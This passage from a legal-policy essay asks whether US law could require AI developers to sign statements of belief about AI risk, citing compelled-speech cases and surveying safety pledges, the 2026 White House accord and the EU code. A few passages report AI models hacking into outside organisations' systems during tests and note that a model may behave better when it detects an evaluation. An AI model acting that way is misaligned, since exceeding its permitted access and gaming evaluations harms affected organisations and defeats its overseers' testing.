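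Under the bills, permission to release a model would depend on what evaluators find out about it, not on a signed opinion. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and that he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month.

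They describe the accord as voluntary. But informality is a disadvantage for developers, because no statute limits what officials may ask for next. Courts can intervene if officials use threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission had sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

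### Forcing a company to disclose facts

A law that requires a developer to publish its test results compels it to speak. Courts allow many such requirements. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or too burdensome.

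The Court applied this rule more strictly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion, and giving a telephone number. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion is a controversial topic. The Court ruled for the centres by five votes to four.

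California had also argued that it could regulate licensed professionals' speech more freely than other people's. Justice Clarence Thomas answered that this would let a state reduce any group's free speech rights "by simply imposing a licensing requirement". So Congress could not require AI developers to get a permit to release a model and then treat their speech as less protected because they need one.

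In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. The court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because a company filling in the report would be giving a view on controversial questions, not just describing its product. California later agreed to stop enforcing those requirements.

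Scientific subjects can be controversial too. California required businesses to warn customers that the weedkiller glyphosate was known to cause cancer. An international agency had called it a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators disagreed. The Ninth Circuit struck down the warning in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), because a state may not make businesses take its side in an unresolved scientific debate.

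### Is an estimate of catastrophic risk a fact?

Suppose two teams at a company run the same 500 tests on model M and agree on every result. The model gives useful help with a dangerous biological task in 15 of the tests, or 3%. One team estimates a 0.1% chance that the model will contribute to an attack killing more than 50 people in the next year. The other estimates 2%, 20 times as high, because it thinks that more people will try and that safeguards are easier to get round.

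On one view, the company's estimate is still a fact that the government can make it disclose. If its directors read "2%" in an internal report before approving the release, it is a fact that they received that estimate, whatever the real risk is. Disclosure also doesn't make the company say anything it didn't already think. Governments demand risk assessments for drugs and power stations, and few people regard these as compelled statements of belief.

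The opposite view is that a law requiring an estimate makes the company form and state an opinion. Nobody can check a one-year forecast of a rare disaster against a long record of similar cases, as an insurer can with house fires. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. One reason was that the requirement made businesses give opinions about what was harmful.

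Both views are partly right. For model M, the 15 results out of 500, the test method and the existence of the 2% estimate are facts, while the claim that 2% is the right number is an opinion. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for company statements to investors in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that the speaker must actually hold it, and that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

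It is therefore legally safer to require a developer to disclose its tests and any estimates it has made than to require it to endorse a number. SB 53 mostly takes the safer approach, since it lets the developer choose its own methods and thresholds. But the social media law also let companies use their own definitions, and the Ninth Circuit still objected. California would have to argue that deaths and property damage are less contested than the meaning of "hate speech". That argument is reasonable for assessments of a particular model but weaker for general claims about AI, which the President was calling a hoax as recently as September.

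### A permit with three requirements

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a permit from the Commerce Department. A developer expects model M to earn $365 million in its first year, or $1 million a day. To apply, the developer must submit test results, promise to report incidents and sign the statement "The company accepts the Department's account of AI risk." According to that account, advanced AI could cause human extinction, and only strict federal oversight can prevent it.

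The department may refuse to consider the application if it lacks the test results. If the limit is 20 harmful answers in 500 tests, model M passes with 15, and the department could lawfully refuse a model that gave 30. Even if a court treated the release as speech and required faster decisions or stronger reasons, the results would still be relevant to whether the model was dangerous.

The promise to report incidents within 72 hours is also easy to defend, because a statute could impose the duty directly and the signature adds little except a record that the company knew about it. But the department should define "incident", or a careful company might hesitate to sign for the same reason as Cramp, the Florida teacher, which was that the wording was unclear.

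The company's chief executive will not sign the statement about AI risk. She thinks extinction is possible, but she also thinks federal oversight would make it more likely by driving careful companies out of business. Her company has passed every test and promised to file every report, and it loses $1 million each day the department delays the permit.

In its defence, the government could call the account of AI risk factual. That would probably fail for the same reason as the cancer warning, and a statement about which policy is right isn't factual. The government could also argue that companies that reject the account are more likely to be reckless. *Baird* is the main obstacle to that argument, and the department would already have evidence that this company had tested its model properly.

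The department's best defence would be to read the statement as New York had read its rule in *Wadmond*, so that "accepts" would mean only that the company is willing to follow the permit rules. A court might agree if the department had consistently told applicants so. But the statement would then repeat the promise the company had already made, and the department could delete it. If the department insisted on keeping the statement, a court might reasonably suspect that the department wanted agreement after all.

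A court would probably strike out the statement and leave the other two requirements in force, unless Congress had made clear that all three must be upheld or struck down together. In the meantime, *Bryson*, the case about the union officer who lied, gives the chief executive a good reason not to sign. If the department only wants companies to know its views, it can ask them to confirm that they have read the account, which is a statement of fact. The department also has a practical reason to prefer that wording, because a later administration could rewrite the account to say that extinction is a myth, and the same company would then have to accept the opposite opinion to release its next model.

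## Where AI developers differ from union officers

*Douds* would support a belief attestation for AI developers only if developers resembled union officers in the ways that mattered to the Court. Most of the differences between them make the attestation harder to defend, but the difference in who signs may help the government a little.

### Can a company hold a belief?

Section 9(h) made each union officer swear to his own opinions, whereas a government contract usually binds a company. If a company signs "We believe advanced AI could cause human extinction", it is unclear whose belief the statement describes, since its directors, researchers and shareholders may disagree with one another.

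The Supreme Court has protected companies' political speech without deciding whether companies have minds. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it ruled for a bank and other companies that wanted to spend money opposing a referendum on income tax. Massachusetts had made such spending a crime. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion relied on the public's interest in hearing what companies have to say. *The Conscience of Corporations and the Right Not to Speak* (Lee, 2020) reports that Powell's papers show this was a simpler way to win a majority than discussing the nature of companies.

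The public's interest in hearing speech is a weaker reason to protect a company that wants to stay silent than one that wants to speak. But in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. Public Util. Comm'n* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a company that wanted to stay silent. California had ordered it to let a consumer group use spare space in its billing envelopes four times a year. Thurgood Marshall, whose vote decided the case, called the interference with the company's speech "very slight", but said the state could not burden one speaker to help another.

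William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the right to stay silent came from freedom of conscience, which belongs to people. He wrote that to credit companies with a "mind" for this purpose "is to confuse metaphor with reality". No other justice joined that part of his opinion.

Rehnquist's view that a company has no mind or conscience would help a government that wanted a company's signature, because signing could not violate the company's conscience. But it would also make the signature nearly useless, because "we believe" would show only that somebody at the company was willing to sign.

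Lee distinguishes cases about harm to a speaker's conscience from cases about the government controlling what the public hears. He prefers the second approach for companies, which lets courts avoid deciding whose conscience counts. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court looked to the shareholders' religious beliefs, but the companies had few owners and relied on a statute, not the First Amendment. Doing the same for Google or Meta would be much harder, because their many shareholders have never agreed on a view of AI.

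The second approach depends on whether the government is dictating one side of a public debate, as it plainly does when it compels a statement about extinction. The Open Society ruling also protected organisations, although they were charities with a mission and most developers are businesses. The difference between a company and an officer therefore helps the government only a little with belief attestations.

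### When named people have to sign

If the form requires named executives or researchers to sign, the difference no longer applies, because they have consciences and *Barnette* and *Baird* protect them directly.

Requiring more people to sign also makes a refusal more likely. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. With six executives, the chance that at least one refuses is about 11%. With 200 researchers, it is about 98%. The company would then have to replace whoever refused or give up the benefit, the same choice section 9(h) gave unions. The First Amendment does not bind the company, so a researcher who lost her job for refusing would have to show that the government was responsible for her dismissal.

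Executives have already put their own names to the White House accord of September 2026. It carries the signatures of Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into other systems;
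- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

These are commitments about what companies will do, so an executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign them honestly. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

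### Do opinions about AI predict dangerous conduct?

Vinson let Congress ask about beliefs because witnesses had described political strikes called by Communist leaders. No comparable record links a developer's opinion about AI to harmful conduct.

AI models have a record of harmful conduct. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta have also reported incidents. But these companies disagree about the danger. Basu describes Anthropic's Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, yet Anthropic had the same kind of accident as less worried competitors.

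The best evidence that opinions matter comes from a 2023 public statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, in effect attesting to a belief without being required to. Three years later, their companies had the best grades in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, Meta got a D+, and three companies failed.

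Nine companies are too few to show that people who fear extinction run more careful companies, though a government lawyer could argue that they do. The three leading companies are also rich and have been developing AI for a long time, which could also explain their lead. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet xAI got an F. None of the nine scored above a C- for its plans to keep humans in control, so even the signatories lacked a convincing plan.

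The government could also argue that it cannot wait to build a record like the one Congress had in 1947, because a strike stops a factory, while a dangerous model might kill thousands of people. That is a good reason to act early against dangerous models, but not a basis for choosing which opinion to screen for. Vinson asked only whether Congress could reasonably believe its witnesses, so a few days of alarming testimony might have satisfied him. After *Brown* and *Baird*, a court would probably want much more. The lack of a record therefore counts heavily against a belief attestation.

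### Which safety promises developers have kept

Developers' record on safety promises is easier to study, and it is mixed.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

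These scores probably understate what companies did, because the researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since a company may have planned the same steps anyway.

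A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Some companies have changed their promises instead of breaking them. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause on its own if a model crossed certain thresholds before safeguards were ready. A researcher at the Future of Life Institute told Krishan that the newest version says Anthropic will consider such a pause only if competitors do the same. She said OpenAI had attached similar conditions to its pledge, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs. A company that openly revises its policy has not lied, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company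 can rewrite it when it becomes expensive to keep.

California law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, but the watchdog says that framework does not cover loss of control.

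The missing tiers are on the public record, whether or not a court would find a violation. The dispute shows that specific commitments are easier to check than statements of belief. An outsider could compare what OpenAI said it would publish with what it published, but nobody could make that comparison for a signed statement that OpenAI takes loss of control seriously.

Voluntary promises may also have more legal force than the companies intended. The commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies could turn their published safety statements into evidence under consumer protection law. A company that advertised a safeguard it did not have would be an obvious target. It would be much harder for the agency to act against a company over an opinion about extinction, because it would have to prove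 that the company did not hold that opinion.

AI developers' record of weakening their promises is a reason to make commitments specific and to check them. It doesn't justify asking for statements of belief, because a company that breaks a public promise is unlikely to be more honest in a declaration nobody can check.

### Testing the model instead of asking the developer

In 1947 nobody could test whether a union officer would call a political strike, but an AI model can be run thousands of times before its release. Vinson rejected punishing political strikes because the punishment would come after the damage. An agency that tests a model before release can act before the damage occurs.

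The US government already evaluates AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A court could point to these evaluations as a less intrusive way to learn about dangerous models than making developers sign statements of belief.

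Tests are imperfect, however. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 500 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to about 6,000 dangerous answers daily. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The tests themselves can go wrong too. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems were able to because somebody had left the test machines connected to the internet.

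Intentions matter too, because a developer could submit a cautious version of a model for testing and remove the safeguards after release. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But a signed statement that Volkswagen's executives cared about clean air would not have exposed the software. Researchers found the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

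The same is true of executives' attitudes to safety. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, what the executives thought of those warnings mattered a great deal. An auditor could learn what they thought by reading the warnings and checking what happened next. A signed statement that they took safety seriously would have been misleading.

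An agency can therefore respond to imperfect tests with more tests, inspections after release, protection for employees who report problems, and questions about a developer's plans. A belief attestation would add very little to these methods. This is probably the most important practical difference from *Douds*, and it counts strongly against asking for beliefs. It also strengthens the case for some commitment attestations, because an agency learns little from testing one version unless the developer promises to release that version.

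Secret arrangements are a different concern, because outsiders can judge a test, or a form that developers sign, only if they can see it. A White House meeting in August 2026 produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government kept private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

### What a developer can get elsewhere

Only the labour board could certify a union or order an employer to bargain with it. How much this matters for AI developers depends on what the government offers and which developers want it.

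The largest developers have other ways to get computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. At the rental price of $2 an hour in the earlier example, that would buy 15 billion processor-hours, or 15,000 times the laboratory's award of a million hours. OpenAI could refuse to sign a form for public computing power with little effect on its work. A university laboratory that refused might have to abandon its project, so the public machine could matter as much to it as the Board did to a weak union.

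Federal contracts fall between these two cases. Most developers have other customers, but a company that makes software for tax offices or armies may have none.

A strong union could win a contract by striking, even without access to the Board, but a developer without a mandatory permit could not lawfully release its model. The government has already come close to imposing such a requirement informally. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Both interventions concerned what the models could do. If officials had instead made release depend on a signed statement of belief, the developers would have had no other way to reach the public.

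These differences matter a good deal under Vinson's balancing, because he weighed how much pressure the law put on unions. They help the government's case when it offers computing power to rich companies and weaken its case when it issues permits. They matter less under the Open Society ruling, in which Roberts did not ask whether the charities could find money elsewhere, so a developer that could easily refuse to sign a belief attestation could still challenge it.

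### Private bodies and the European code

The First Amendment limits American governments, so it gives developers no protection from similar demands by private bodies or foreign governments.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could ask its members to sign a statement about extinction, as long as the government did not prompt the request.

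The European Union already has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI to sign, published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few that make the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, providers that sign show that they intend to follow the code. The Commission then focuses on whether they do, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty.

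A provider that does not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must still obey the AI Act, but has to show in some other way that it complies. It keeps its access to the European market, whereas a union that did not file affidavits lost the National Labor Relations Board's help altogether. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

The law behind the code is mandatory. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Signing the code offers more legal certainty, so a company facing such fines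 has a strong reason to sign and makes that choice under some pressure.

Even so, the code asks for commitments about documents, copyright and safety measures. A developer that thinks the AI Act is foolish can sign the code, follow it and keep saying so. An American agency could probably offer developers a similar bargain without violating the First Amendment, provided the underlying duties were lawful and the form did not ask for opinions.

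If the Commission did ask for opinions, an American developer could not use *Barnette* or the Open Society ruling to challenge the request in Europe. The developer would have to rely on the protections for free thought and expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
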